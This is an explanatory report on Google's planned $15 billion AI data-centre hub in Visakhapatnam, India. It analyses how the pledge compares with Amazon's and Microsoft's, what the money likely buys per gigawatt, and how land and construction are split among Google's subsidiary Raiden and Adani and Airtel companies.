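# Google's $15 billion AI data-centre project in India

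## Google's pledge and the $80 billion total

Google has pledged about $15 billion from 2026 to 2030 for a planned AI hub at Visakhapatnam (Vizag), a port city in the state of Andhra Pradesh on India's east coast. The company uses the name "AI hub" for the data centres, their electricity supply, the undersea cables and the fibre that runs inland. The plan now has three data-centre campuses, none of which is in operation. The first phase is due to open in 2028, according to *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

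Google announced the hub on 14 October 2025, at an event it hosted in New Delhi ahead of India's AI summit the following February. India's finance and IT ministers attended, as did N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. The $15 billion pledge exceeded the $6 billion and $10 billion given in earlier reports, and Google (2025) called it the company's largest investment in India to date. Google planned to develop a data-centre campus of "gigawatt-scale" computing capacity with the telecom operator Airtel and AdaniConneX, a joint venture of India's Adani Group. The money would also pay for an "international subsea gateway", where several fibre-optic cables from abroad come ashore on the coast. Google also promised to work with local partners on new transmission lines, clean power generation and energy storage in Andhra Pradesh.

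The computers will run Google's own products, including Search, YouTube and the Gemini models, and serve customers who rent computing power from Google Cloud. *Power, water, jobs* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, describes the site as Google's biggest AI hub outside the United States. Google pitched the project to the American government as well as the Indian one. A forecast it commissioned from the consultancy Access Partnership put the benefit to American GDP at $15 billion or more over the same five years. Google gave the result without the method, so the forecast is weak evidence.

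### Gigawatts and crores

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that holds thousands of computers running day and night. Nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, and the chips that train and run AI models produce a lot of it in a small space. A large data centre needs a strong grid connection, a cooling system (which often uses water) and fibre-optic lines to carry data in and out. Prokerala's *India among frontrunners in global race for AI data centres* (2026) lists the same needs and adds that much of the investment has gone to coastal cities such as Mumbai and Chennai because they are near undersea cables.

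Companies usually state the size of a large data centre in units of power, because floor area is a poor guide to how much computing goes on inside. A gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts, and measures the rate at which a site can draw electricity. A site that ran at a full gigawatt for a year would consume about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. For comparison, the Australian data-centre operator AirTrunk has 600 megawatts in development across Mumbai, Chennai and Hyderabad. Google's phrase "gigawatt-scale" indicates only an order of magnitude, and the company's announcement did not give an exact capacity.

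Indian official documents give money in crores of rupees. A crore is ten million and a lakh is 100,000, so a lakh crore is one trillion. Indian writers also place commas differently, grouping digits in twos to the left of the last three. For example, Amazon's *AWS’s long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores* (2023) gives a single pledge as both INR 1,05,600 crores and $12.7 billion. The rupee figure is 105,600 crore in Western notation, or 1.056 trillion rupees, which implies a rate of about 83 rupees to the dollar.

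The exchange rate has moved since then. In December 2025 India TV's *Why big tech is betting big on India* converted $17.5 billion to about Rs 1.58 lakh crore, or roughly 90 rupees to the dollar. At that rate $1 billion is about Rs 9,000 crore and Google's $15 billion is about Rs 1.35 lakh crore. Conversions in press releases are often inconsistent. AirTrunk equates 3,000 billion rupees with $30 billion, a rate of 100, and a few paragraphs later equates Rs 10,000 crore with $1.2 billion, a rate of 83. When a state order gives a sum in rupees, that figure is more reliable than a dollar conversion.

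### How IANS reached "nearly $80 billion"

On 2 July 2026, the Indian news agency IANS reported that global technology companies had committed nearly $80 billion to "AI and cloud infrastructure" in India (*India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments*). IANS took the figure from an analysis by One World Outlook. It combines Google's $15 billion pledge with $48 billion from Amazon and $17.5 billion from Microsoft. The three commitments add up to $80.5 billion, slightly more than the reported total.

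The $80 billion total is not all for AI and cloud infrastructure, because it includes Amazon's $48 billion, which covers everything the company plans to invest in India through 2030. Amazon says "over $21 billion" of that is for AI and cloud infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. The remaining $27 billion or so is for its other businesses, which include online shopping, fast grocery delivery and entertainment. Amazon plans to open more than 20 warehouses and more than 100 delivery stations in India in 2026.

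IANS wrongly reported that Amazon's "fresh commitment" of June 2026 included more than $21 billion for AI and cloud. The fresh commitment was only $13 billion. By Amazon's account, the company pledged $35 billion in 2025 "across all its businesses", then added the $13 billion for AI and cloud, which brought the overall plan to $48 billion and the AI and cloud part to just over $21 billion. About $8 billion of the AI and cloud money must therefore have been part of the earlier $35 billion.

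Some of that $8 billion may come from an even earlier pledge. In May 2023 Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud arm, pledged to invest $12.7 billion in Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030. In December 2025 Amazon (2025) said it was "on track" to invest the same $12.7 billion. The new total probably includes the unspent remainder of the 2023 pledge, though Amazon has not shown how it calculated that total.

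Microsoft's figure matches its announcement but also covers more than buildings and chips. In December 2025, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure, training programmes and "ongoing operations", which include its workforce of more than 22,000 people in India. It gave no breakdown, but salaries could be a substantial part. At an assumed $50,000 per employee per year, they would come to $4.4 billion over the four years of the pledge. IANS did not count a separate $3 billion that Microsoft announced in January 2025 and expected to finish spending by the end of 2026. The $17.5 billion pledge was unchanged as of September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Satya Nadella Backs India’s AI Potential*.

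Counting only the AI and cloud portion of Amazon's Indian budget brings the three pledges to about $53.5 billion and raises Google's share from about 19% to about 28%. Both percentages are approximate. Amazon's "over $21 billion" is a minimum, so Google's share may be slightly lower. Excluding Microsoft's spending on training and payroll would raise it to about 31%, based on the salary guess above. Google's $15 billion covers cables and energy works as well as computing, but these exist to serve the hub.

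| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in the IANS total | $48 billion | $17.5 billion | $15 billion |
| Period | 2026–2030 | 2026–2029 | 2026–2030 |
| AI and cloud part | over $21 billion | not broken down | all, with cables and energy works |
| Average per year, AI and cloud | about $4.2 billion | up to $4.4 billion | $3 billion |
| Where | Mumbai and Hyderabad | Hyderabad, Chennai, Pune and others | Visakhapatnam |

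Microsoft's pledge runs for four years and the other two for five, so comparing totals understates how fast Microsoft plans to spend. The yearly averages assume even spending, but construction budgets rarely run evenly, and none of the three companies published a schedule. On these averages, Google spends the least. But it is the only one putting its whole pledge into a single city, so its pledge can matter much more to one state government than Microsoft's larger one.

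The total has grown, and reports have described it differently. On 10 December 2025, Lokmat Times' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google bet big on India with massive $67.5 billion investments* (2025), also an IANS story, added up the same three companies' investments when Amazon's plan stood at $35 billion. Amazon's extra $13 billion brings that total to $80.5 billion. Days before the July IANS story, ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026), which covered a report by the brokerage ICICI Securities, described the same $80.5 billion as money for "AI-focused data centre infrastructure". That description is stronger than IANS's and further from what Amazon has promised.

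Ahmed (2025), in *Why Big Tech Has Committed Almost $80 Billion To India*, had already reached a similar figure in December by adding "a few other players" to the three companies. Because the totals include different companies, two articles that both give $80 billion do not independently confirm each other. Ahmed is enthusiastic about the pledges but also warned that some would take longer than planned, shrink or be renegotiated.

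### The February date

Some reports date Google's plan to February 2026, four months too late. IANS's *Global firms double down on India with multi-billion dollar investment commitments* (2026), published on 25 June, states that Google "unveiled" its $15 billion plan in February. ANI's *Global CEOs Invest Billions in India's Future* (2026), published the same day, makes the same error. But IANS had already counted Google's $15 billion in its December total.

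The mistake probably goes back to the AI summit in New Delhi, where Google launched America-India Connect, a programme of new fibre-optic routes between the United States, India and the Southern Hemisphere. Google's post for the summit, *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), describes the $15 billion as "recently announced" and presents only the cable programme as new. But *Google Announces $15 Billion ‘America-India Connect’ Subsea Cable Initiative* (2026), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, attached the whole sum to the cables. Anyone relying on that headline could mistake the $15 billion for a cable budget, or count it twice, once for October and once for February. An Associated Press report from the same week, *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026), correctly gives the October date.

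### Pledges outside the total

IANS's total covers three American companies and leaves out several plans of similar or greater size. AirTrunk, backed by the investment firm Blackstone, plans to invest $30 billion in India by 2030 and build five gigawatts of capacity. This is twice Google's sum, but the commitment is less firm. Capital Brief's *AirTrunk signs letters of intent for $42 billion investment* (the title is in Australian dollars) reports that the plan depends on customer demand, supporting infrastructure, subsea cables and help from state governments. The Adani Group has announced $100 billion for a five-gigawatt AI platform by 2035, five years after Google's pledge ends. Roy reports that the Indian government hopes for as much as $200 billion in data-centre investment altogether.

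These sums can't simply be added to the $80.5 billion, because some of the same spending may be counted in both. AirTrunk builds data centres for other companies to use, and its likely customers are the large cloud firms, so a tenant's pledge and AirTrunk's own could cover the same building. The risk of double counting is more direct with Adani, whose joint venture is Google's partner at Visakhapatnam. Some money would be counted twice if Adani includes its spending there in its $100 billion and Google includes the same facilities in its $15 billion. It isn't clear from either company's headline figure whether this is the case.

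### What Google already had in India

Google was a large investor in India before the hub. It has research and development centres in Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Pune, and intends to use their software and hardware designs at Visakhapatnam. Google Cloud has run a cloud region (a cluster of data centres from which it sells computing) in Mumbai since 2017 and opened a second in the Delhi area in 2021.

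In July 2020 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the Google for India Digitization Fund, worth about $10 billion over five to seven years. A good part of it went into shares in Indian companies. Google paid about $4.5 billion for a 7.7% stake in Jio Platforms, the telecom and digital business of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, and in 2022 committed up to $1 billion to Airtel, now one of its partners in the hub. In August 2025, about six weeks before the Visakhapatnam announcement, Google and Reliance set out a plan for a cloud region at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat, to provide AI computing for Reliance's own businesses.

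Google did not say in October 2025 whether the $15 billion includes any of its spending on the regions in Mumbai and Delhi, the Jamnagar project or the shares in Jio and Airtel. The question arises because Amazon's older pledge seems to have carried over into its newer one. The best evidence is Google's blog post *Our First AI Hub in India, Powered by a $15 Billion Investment*, which says that "this capital will establish" the hub in Visakhapatnam. On a plain reading, that excludes the other investments.

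Early spending at Visakhapatnam could in principle count towards both the $15 billion pledge and Google's 2020 fund. The fund's seven-year limit runs to the middle of 2027, so it overlaps with the first year and a half of the hub's budget, and Google said at the start that the fund would pay for infrastructure as well as shares. But most of the $15 billion is budgeted for after the fund ends, so most of it is probably new money.

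## What the $15 billion buys

The reported size of Google's investment in Visakhapatnam rose from $6 billion to $15 billion in less than three months, while the planned capacity stayed at about one gigawatt. Neither Google nor the state has published a full explanation of the increase. The figures came from different people and covered different things, which may account for some of the difference.

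### From $6 billion to $15 billion

The first figure appeared in July 2025, in Reuters' *Google to invest $6 billion in southern India data centre, sources say*. Two Andhra Pradesh government officials told Reuters that Google would spend $6 billion on a one-gigawatt data centre and its power infrastructure, including $2 billion for renewable energy to run the site. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond to Reuters. The state's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, would not discuss Google, but said that some investments were not yet public and that the state would announce them in October.

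On 8 October 2025 the State Investment Promotion Board (SIPB), which recommends large investments to the state cabinet, approved a proposal from Google's subsidiary Raiden Infotech India. The state valued it at about $10 billion, or Rs 87,520 crore, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Gets Andhra Nod for $10 Billion Vizag Data Center Cluster*. The capacity was still one gigawatt, on three campuses at Tarluvada, Adavivaram and Rambilli, so the extra $4 billion did not buy more power capacity. Three campuses need more land and grid connections than one, but that is unlikely to double the cost of a data centre. More likely, the July figure left out most of the computers and the October figure included some. This is an inference from what such sites cost, and no official has confirmed it.

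Google announced the $15 billion six days later. The only new items it named were the undersea cables and inland fibre, since the July figure had already included energy. Chief minister N. Chandrababu Naidu presented the change as a real increase. He said that day that Google had earlier announced $10 billion and then raised it to $15 billion, according to a Press Trust of India (PTI) report in The Week, *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025).

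| | July 2025 | 8 October 2025 | 14 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $6 billion | about $10 billion (Rs 87,520 crore) | about $15 billion |
| Who gave it | two state officials, to Reuters | the state government | Google |
| Capacity | 1 GW | 1 GW | "gigawatt-scale" |
| Named contents | data centre, power infrastructure, $2 billion of renewables | data centres on three campuses | data centres, energy, fibre, subsea gateway |
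| Cost per gigawatt | $6 billion, or $4 billion without renewables | about $10 billion | about $15 billion, if the capacity is 1 GW |

Dhruvaraj still gave the headline figure as $15 billion in October 2026. On 1 December 2026, the state government and Google announced that they would add local assembly of AI hardware and a logistics operation (The New Indian Express, *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure*, 2026). It is unclear whether the $15 billion covers these additions.

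### Why the state order gives Rs 87,520 crore

The Government Order that grants Raiden its incentives values the project at Rs 87,520 crore, two-thirds of Google's figure. The simplest explanation is timing. The order implements a decision the cabinet took on 10 October, two days after the SIPB meeting and four days before Google's announcement, so it uses the value in the proposal the cabinet was considering. The documented dates explain why the order has the older number, but not what the other $5 billion is for.

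The exchange rate can't account for the gap. Rs 87,520 crore is 875.2 billion rupees, which equals $10 billion at a rate of 87.52 rupees to the dollar. At the same rate, $15 billion would be Rs 1,31,280 crore. The two figures would match only at about 58 rupees to the dollar, a rate last seen more than a decade ago. The rupee has weakened since the order, which has widened the gap slightly. At 90 to the dollar, Rs 87,520 crore is about $9.7 billion. The state probably converted a round $10 billion into rupees, which would explain why the rupee figure looks so precise.

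A difference in scope is more plausible. PTI's account of the order describes data centres of more than 1,000 megawatts in Visakhapatnam and the neighbouring Anakapalli district. It mentions a cable landing station, the building where an undersea cable comes ashore, only as an option. The state would provide up to 15 acres for one once the company confirmed that it wanted the land. Google's announcement included the cable gateway as a firm part of the plan. This suggests that the cables account for some of the missing $5 billion, but probably not all of it, because a long undersea cable typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars and $5 billion would pay for many of them.

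Energy may explain some of the rest. The officials who spoke to Reuters counted $2 billion of renewables, which the state may have left out when it valued the data centres. Alexander Smith, who works on infrastructure and energy for Google in the Asia-Pacific region, told the newspaper Business Standard in August 2026 that a complete set of AI infrastructure needs cable equipment, renewable generation and transmission lines as well as data centres. *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* (Deshmukh, 2026) summarises the interview in Japanese. Smith's list is consistent with the $15 billion covering more than data centres, but he did not give a sum for any item.

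Some of the money may also be for places other than Visakhapatnam. In *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, a speech to the New Delhi summit in February, Pichai (2026) called the hub "part of our $15 billion infrastructure investment in India". Taken literally, this means the $15 billion covers more than the hub. The October 2025 announcement, which tied the money to the hub, deserves more weight because speeches tend to be worded more loosely. But the cable routes Google launched at the same summit extend well beyond one city, and Pichai's description could plausibly include their Indian parts.

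Running costs might also explain why Google's total is higher than the state's valuation, though the evidence is thin. Google's announcement refers to "data center operations", and Microsoft's Indian pledge explicitly includes operating expenses. If Google counts electricity bills and salaries up to 2030, its total would exceed a state valuation that covers only construction and equipment. The amount would be modest, because the first phase does not open until 2028.

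### What a gigawatt costs

The price of a data centre depends mostly on whether it includes the computers. Specialised AI chips, servers and networking equipment cost several times as much as the building and its electrical and cooling systems, and are replaced much sooner.

Two recent figures suggest that the building and power systems for a data centre in India cost roughly $4 billion to $6 billion per gigawatt. The lower figure is the July 2025 estimate for one gigawatt, excluding renewables. The higher one comes from AirTrunk's plan to spend $30 billion on five gigawatts. AirTrunk's tenants would normally bring their own computers, so its figure should be close to the price of a building ready for machines. Both figures are estimates for unfinished projects, and actual costs could be higher. The Adani Group's figure of $100 billion for five gigawatts is $20 billion per gigawatt, which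 suggests that it includes energy, equipment or both.

A site full of AI chips costs far more. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, told investors that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products make up about $35 billion. Huang benefits if investors expect large orders, but Nvidia knows its own prices. On this estimate, Google's pledge would cover 25% to 30% of the cost of a gigawatt.

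Google should be able to build for less. It designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), so it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, though it does not publish what the chips cost to make and install. Construction is also cheaper in India than at the American sites Huang probably had in mind. The fairest test is to subtract the Indian cost of buildings and energy from $15 billion and see how many machines the remainder could buy.

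Suppose that Google spends $2 billion on renewables, as in the July plan, and $4 billion to $6 billion on buildings and power systems. That leaves $7 billion to $9 billion for machines:

$15 billion − $2 billion − $6 billion = $7 billion

$15 billion − $2 billion − $4 billion = $9 billion

At Nvidia's $35 billion per gigawatt, this would equip 200 to 260 megawatts. If Google's own chips cost half as much per gigawatt, it would equip 400 to 510 megawatts. These estimates are slightly too high because they leave out the cost of the cables.

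Google would have more left for machines, about $13 billion, if AdaniConneX and Airtel paid for the buildings themselves and Google did not count their spending in its total.

| | Left for machines | Capacity filled at $35 billion per GW | Capacity filled at $17.5 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google pays $6 billion for buildings | $7 billion | 200 MW | 400 MW |
| Google pays $4 billion for buildings | $9 billion | about 260 MW | about 510 MW |
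| Partners pay for buildings | $13 billion | about 370 MW | about 740 MW |

The money would not fill a gigawatt with machines in any of these cases. With Google paying $4 billion for the buildings, the machines would have to cost no more than $9 billion per gigawatt to fill one, about a quarter of Nvidia's figure. That price is hard to believe for a site that houses mainly AI chips. It is more plausible if much of the hub runs ordinary servers for Search and YouTube, which cost less per watt.

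Alphabet's accounts allow a second check. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet (2026) put servers and network equipment at about 60% of its "technical infrastructure" by cost, with land, buildings and related assets making up the rest. Applied to $15 billion, that ratio gives $9 billion for machines and $6 billion for buildings. The $6 billion happens to match AirTrunk's price for one gigawatt. The ratio covers everything Alphabet has in service worldwide, including sites from before the AI boom, so machines would normally make up a larger share of the cost of a new AI campus. A 60 to 40 split at Visakhapatnam would suggest a campus with a lot of empty space.

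The state's incentives also hint at the split. Andhra Pradesh agreed to refund its share of the sales tax on construction, up to Rs 2,245 crore. India usually taxes construction work at 18%, and half goes to the state. If officials set the limit at the tax they expected to collect, they expected about Rs 25,000 crore ($2.9 billion) of construction. That is less than 30% of the state's Rs 87,520 crore valuation, which would leave most of it for equipment and land. But the limit may simply reflect bargaining, so this is only weak evidence that the valuation includes a substantial number of machines.

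The $15 billion most likely pays for the buildings, the power supply, the cables and a first batch of computers that uses between a fifth and a half of the planned gigawatt. Google's wording allows for this, since the campus it promised is "capable of gigawatt-scale compute capacity", which describes how much the site could hold. Smith's timetable is also consistent with this. Deshmukh reports that Google aims to finish all phases within five years of August 2026, which runs into 2031, after the pledge period ends. To fill the site by 2030, Google would probably have to spend tens of billions of dollars more, or find someone else to do so.

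### A small part of Alphabet's budget

Google's average of $3 billion a year is small compared with the budget of its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet spent about $91.5 billion on property and equipment in 2025, a total calculated from the quarterly figures and growth rates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). It expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

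| | Alphabet's capital spending | $3 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $91.5 billion | 3.3% |
| 2026 (expected) | about $200 billion | 1.5% |
| 2027 (expected) | about $300 billion | 1% |

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $15 billion about every 27 days. Rijo calculates that it must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year, more than four times the Indian pledge.

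Alphabet, Google's parent, has more than doubled its budget since Google pledged the $15 billion, but the pledge has stayed the same. Even a fully equipped gigawatt at Huang's price would take up only about a quarter of Alphabet's capital spending for 2026. Google can afford to spend well over $15 billion if it wants more computing power in India.

The same budget is under some strain, though. Alphabet's free cash flow (the cash its businesses bring in minus its capital spending) was negative in both the second and third quarters of 2026. In the third quarter the company raised $28.7 billion by issuing notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares. If investors forced Alphabet to cut back, cancelling the Indian hub would save little, but the company would probably look for projects it could delay without breaking a contract.

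### Money spent so far

Google started construction in April 2026, so it has spent some of the money, but the amount is not public. In the August interview, Smith repeated the $15 billion figure for 2026–2030, but Deshmukh's summary of the interview includes no figure for spending so far.

Alphabet's accounts do not show spending on the Indian project separately. Spending on an unfinished data centre would normally appear under assets "not yet in service", which the company reports only as a worldwide total. That total was $122.8 billion at the end of June 2026, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. The notes on leases and purchase commitments break down the amounts by type of contract and do not mention India.

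Google has not said how it will divide the total between data centres, energy and cables, or published a yearly schedule. Land and construction come first, and companies usually install the expensive chips shortly before a building opens because chips lose value quickly. With the first phase due in 2028, Google may well spend less than $3 billion in 2026 and considerably more towards the end of the decade. Low spending by the end of 2026 would not be a sign of trouble.

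### What "committed" means

Google calls the $15 billion a "landmark commitment", but its parent, Alphabet, uses "commitments" more strictly in its accounts, to mean contracts that run for more than a year and oblige it to pay fixed or guaranteed amounts. These came to $707 billion at the end of June 2026 and, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), $924.4 billion at the end of September. Most of the June total was for long-term supply agreements, which secure parts and manufacturing capacity for Alphabet's computing equipment. The energy contracts, some of which last 26 years, generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum quantity of power whether or not it uses it.

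Google's pledge for Visakhapatnam is not known to be binding. PTI reported that the state had "signed a mega deal" with Google, but neither side has disclosed a term that obliges Google to spend $15 billion or penalises it for spending less. Google's own figure is approximate. Contracts within the project, such as those with builders, will bind Google as it signs them, but their value is unknown.

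The state has attached conditions to its incentives. For example, it will extend Raiden's electricity discount beyond ten years only if the project reaches the investment and capacity that the company proposed. The proposed investment in the order is Rs 87,520 crore. Google could apparently meet the investment condition by spending about $10 billion, so the other $5 billion is only a promise by the company.

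Alphabet's large contracts make it likely that Google will buy the machines, and some of the chips that end up at Visakhapatnam may already be part of the $924.4 billion. But those contracts are with suppliers, and Google can generally choose where to install what it buys. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of leases for data centres and energy that had not yet started by the end of September. Three months earlier the figure was $85.2 billion, mainly for data centres. If Google rents buildings from its Indian partners, its obligations would be included in that total, and a long lease would commit it to the city more firmly than the pledge does. Much of the rent would fall due after 2030, however, and it is unclear whether Google would count it towards the $15 billion.

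## The Indian partners and who owns what

Google will probably be a tenant in its first data centres at Visakhapatnam. Its subsidiary Raiden Infotech India holds the state's approvals for the AI hub, but Adani Group companies own or lease the land at all three campuses. AdaniConneX, the group's joint venture with the American firm EdgeConneX, has a contract to build the first 400 megawatts and plans to borrow most of the cost. Airtel has promised a data centre, a cable landing station and fibre, but has not said how much it will spend.

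### How Raiden brings in partners

The state promised the project's incentives to Raiden, but Raiden can name other companies to the state as "notified partners". These partners may then receive land and, if the state agrees, incentives. Raiden has named six, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam* (2025). Adani Infra (India), AdaniConneX India and Adani Power India belong to the Adani Group. Bharti Airtel, Nxtra Data and Nxtra Vizag belong to the Airtel group.

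This arrangement has an ordinary commercial reason. A refund of sales tax on construction is no use to Google if another company pays the builders, and a developer that neither owns nor leases a site will struggle to borrow against it.

Raiden, Google's subsidiary, asked the state to allot all three sites to Adani Infra, which it called the "primary notified partner". The state's industrial land agency, APIIC, had already identified the sites. The cabinet agreed to the request on 28 November 2025, and an order of 2 December permitted the transfer of 480 acres, later increased to about 600.

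Raiden also asked the state to let its partners claim all the incentives promised to the project. Outlook Business quotes the order's approval of the land transfer but mentions the incentives only as a request. The state may well have approved that request, since the partner arrangement would make little sense otherwise. How Google, Adani and Airtel would divide the money is not public.

### The companies that hold the land

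Adani Infra set up a special purpose vehicle (a company created for one project) for each campus rather than holding the sites directly. On 26 September 2026, two of these companies, Vizag Mega Data Center Park and Vizag Rambilli Data Center Park, took title to the Tarluvada and Rambilli sites respectively, the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) reported. Neither deed is in the name of Google or Raiden, although the newspaper's headline announced that the registration of land "for Google" was complete.

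Adani Infra fully owns both companies, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*, published in April 2026. It also owns Vizag Hyperscale Data Center Park, which leases the Adavivaram site. There is no sign that the shares have changed hands since April. In August, Andhrajyothy still described all three as affiliates of Adani Infra. *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance* (Thyagarajan, 2026) described Vizag Hyperscale the same way in October.

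| Company | Owner | Known role |
|---|---|---|
| Raiden Infotech India | Google | holds the state's approvals and incentives |
| Adani Infra (India) | Adani Group | primary notified partner, parent of the site companies |
| Vizag Mega Data Center Park | Adani Infra | owns the Tarluvada land |
| Vizag Rambilli Data Center Park | Adani Infra | owns the Rambilli land |
| Vizag Hyperscale Data Center Park | Adani Infra | leases the Adavivaram land |
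| AdaniConneX | Adani Enterprises 50%, EdgeConneX 50% | contract for the first 400 MW |
| Adani Power India | Adani Group | notified partner, no role announced |
| Bharti Airtel | its own shareholders | fibre and cable landing station |
| Nxtra Data and Nxtra Vizag | Airtel group | notified partners for Airtel's data-centre business |

AdaniConneX is missing from this chain of land ownership. If Adani Infra owns the site companies outright, EdgeConneX has no stake in the land its joint venture is building on. But PTI (2026) describes the campuses as AdaniConneX's. Either AdaniConneX will rent the sites from its sister companies, or Adani Infra will transfer the site companies to it. Lenders would want this settled, because they usually take security over both the land and the building.

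The site companies also hold the environmental clearances, and by 2026 Adani Infra was making its own requests to the state. On 17 April the IT department granted several of these requests. Among other things, it agreed to help all three sites get any clearance they needed from the nearby wildlife sanctuary and from the navy's submarine base near Rambilli.

### What the state approved in August 2026

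On 12 August 2026 the SIPB recommended changes to the land agreements that Adani Infra had proposed, and the government issued the order on 20 August. Most of the changes make the project easier to finance. Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Okays Lease of Land in Vizag* (2026) gives the terms:

- The agreements now allow external commercial borrowing, meaning loans from foreign lenders, and finance from institutions that the central government has approved.
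- If a site company breaches its agreement, it has 30 days to put things right before the state can begin to cancel the deal.
- The agreements contain stronger assurances about title, ownership and whether the land is usable.
- The companies' liability for "enhanced compensation" stops at 10% of the land cost they had paid when they signed the sale agreement.

The last of these shifts some risk to the public. In India, people whose land the state has acquired can ask a court for more money, sometimes years later. If the courts awarded them a large increase, the site companies would pay up to the limit and the state would presumably pay the rest.

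The 30-day period matters to lenders as much as to Adani. A bank that has lent against a site could lose its security if the state took the land back, so it wants the borrower to have time to fix the problem. Such clauses are common in large infrastructure projects. These appeared in August, which suggests that Adani was preparing to raise loans. That fits what it had told investors two weeks before the SIPB met.

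The government also agreed to lease 5.84 acres of city land at Adavivaram to Vizag Hyperscale. The yearly rent is 3% of the land's official registration value and rises by 5% every five years. To do this, the state had to amend an order of 1 May "as a special case". Andhrajyothy reports that builders and suppliers must also register in Andhra Pradesh, so that the state receives its share of the goods and services tax on their work.

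### AdaniConneX's contract

AdaniConneX will build the data centres and take part in the energy projects. When it announced the partnership, Adani Group (2025) promised "co-investment" with Google in transmission lines, clean power generation and energy storage, but did not use that word for the data centres.

The joint venture, AdaniConneX, dates from 2021 and is still small. The *Business Segment Performance Review* in the annual report of its parent, Adani Enterprises, puts its working capacity at a little over 55 megawatts and its order book at more than 560. In July 2026 Adani Enterprises' chief financial officer, Jugeshinder Singh, announced a new 400-megawatt contract on the company's *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). An AdaniConneX spokesperson told Outlook Business (2026) that this was the first phase Google had awarded to the joint venture within the one-gigawatt hub.

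The contract is for about six times the capacity AdaniConneX now runs. EdgeConneX has built and operated more than 80 data centres worldwide, which makes up for some of AdaniConneX's inexperience, though Adani Enterprises does not claim that any of them was on this scale.

Singh also told investors that AdaniConneX had now signed contracts for "roughly 1 GW". That figure covers the company's customers across India, not the gigawatt planned for the hub. The earlier order book of about 560 megawatts plus the new 400 comes to 960, close to Singh's total. At Visakhapatnam, 400 megawatts was under contract in July and the other 600 was still only planned. Singh said only that "other parts" would follow.

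### Will Google own the buildings?

Neither Google nor Adani has published the contract, but Singh's description of the financing strongly suggests a long lease or something close to it. AdaniConneX plans to borrow 70% to 80% of the construction cost for about seven years and repay the loans from service contracts that should bring in revenue for roughly ten years. It is aiming for a return of about 12% a year in dollar terms. A builder that planned to sell the finished data centre to Google would not need ten years of income to repay its debts.

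The customer will supply the graphics processing units, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. So Google would own the computers, AdaniConneX would own the building and its power and cooling systems, and Adani's site companies would hold the land. The annual report calls this kind of work "build-to-suit", meaning the developer designs a data centre for one customer, and describes it as a long-term partnership.

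The evidence is weaker for the rest of the hub. Google could buy or build later phases itself, although it would need the land or a lease from Adani. It may also part-own the power lines and storage, given the promise of co-investment. The companies have said only that they will set up Airtel's data centre "jointly", which could mean shared ownership or a landlord and tenant working together.

### What Adani will spend

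In November 2025 Singh estimated that AdaniConneX might invest up to $5 billion in the hub, according to Reuters' *India's Adani seeks up to $5 billion investment in Google data center* (2025). The Edge Singapore reported that the details were not yet final. EdgeConneX owns half of AdaniConneX, so the Adani Group would not necessarily provide all of that money.

In July 2026 Singh said construction would cost Rs 70 crore to Rs 75 crore per megawatt, excluding the customer's chips. For 400 megawatts that comes to Rs 28,000 crore to Rs 30,000 crore, or $3.1 billion to $3.3 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. With 70% to 80% of it borrowed, the owners would have to contribute Rs 5,600 crore to Rs 9,000 crore. If Adani Enterprises and EdgeConneX split this equally, Adani's share would be about $300 million to $500 million in cash. Adani Enterprises raised more than enough to cover that in July,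 Rs 15,000 crore from share sales, but reserved none of it for Visakhapatnam.

| | First phase | Whole hub |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 400 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Construction cost at Singh's price | Rs 28,000–30,000 crore | Rs 70,000–75,000 crore |
| In dollars, at 90 rupees | $3.1–3.3 billion | $7.8–8.3 billion |
| Under contract to AdaniConneX, July 2026 | yes | only the first phase |

At this price, the $5 billion Singh cited in November would pay for 600 to 640 megawatts, which is more than the first phase but less than the full gigawatt. Oneindia's *AdaniConneX to Build 1 GW AI-Ready Data Center Platform in Visakhapatnam* puts the cost of one gigawatt at about $10 billion. That is plausible for a full build with some energy works, but the article is undated and reads like promotion, so Singh's statements to investors deserve more weight.

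Singh's price is also well above the $4 billion to $6 billion per gigawatt implied by the July 2025 estimate for the hub and by AirTrunk's plans. But Thyagarajan gives Rs 17,700 crore for a 512-megawatt data centre in the project, at Adavivaram, which is about Rs 35 crore per megawatt, or half of Singh's price. The lower figure may leave out much of the electrical and cooling equipment. Singh's is probably the better guide, because it comes from the company that has to finance the work.

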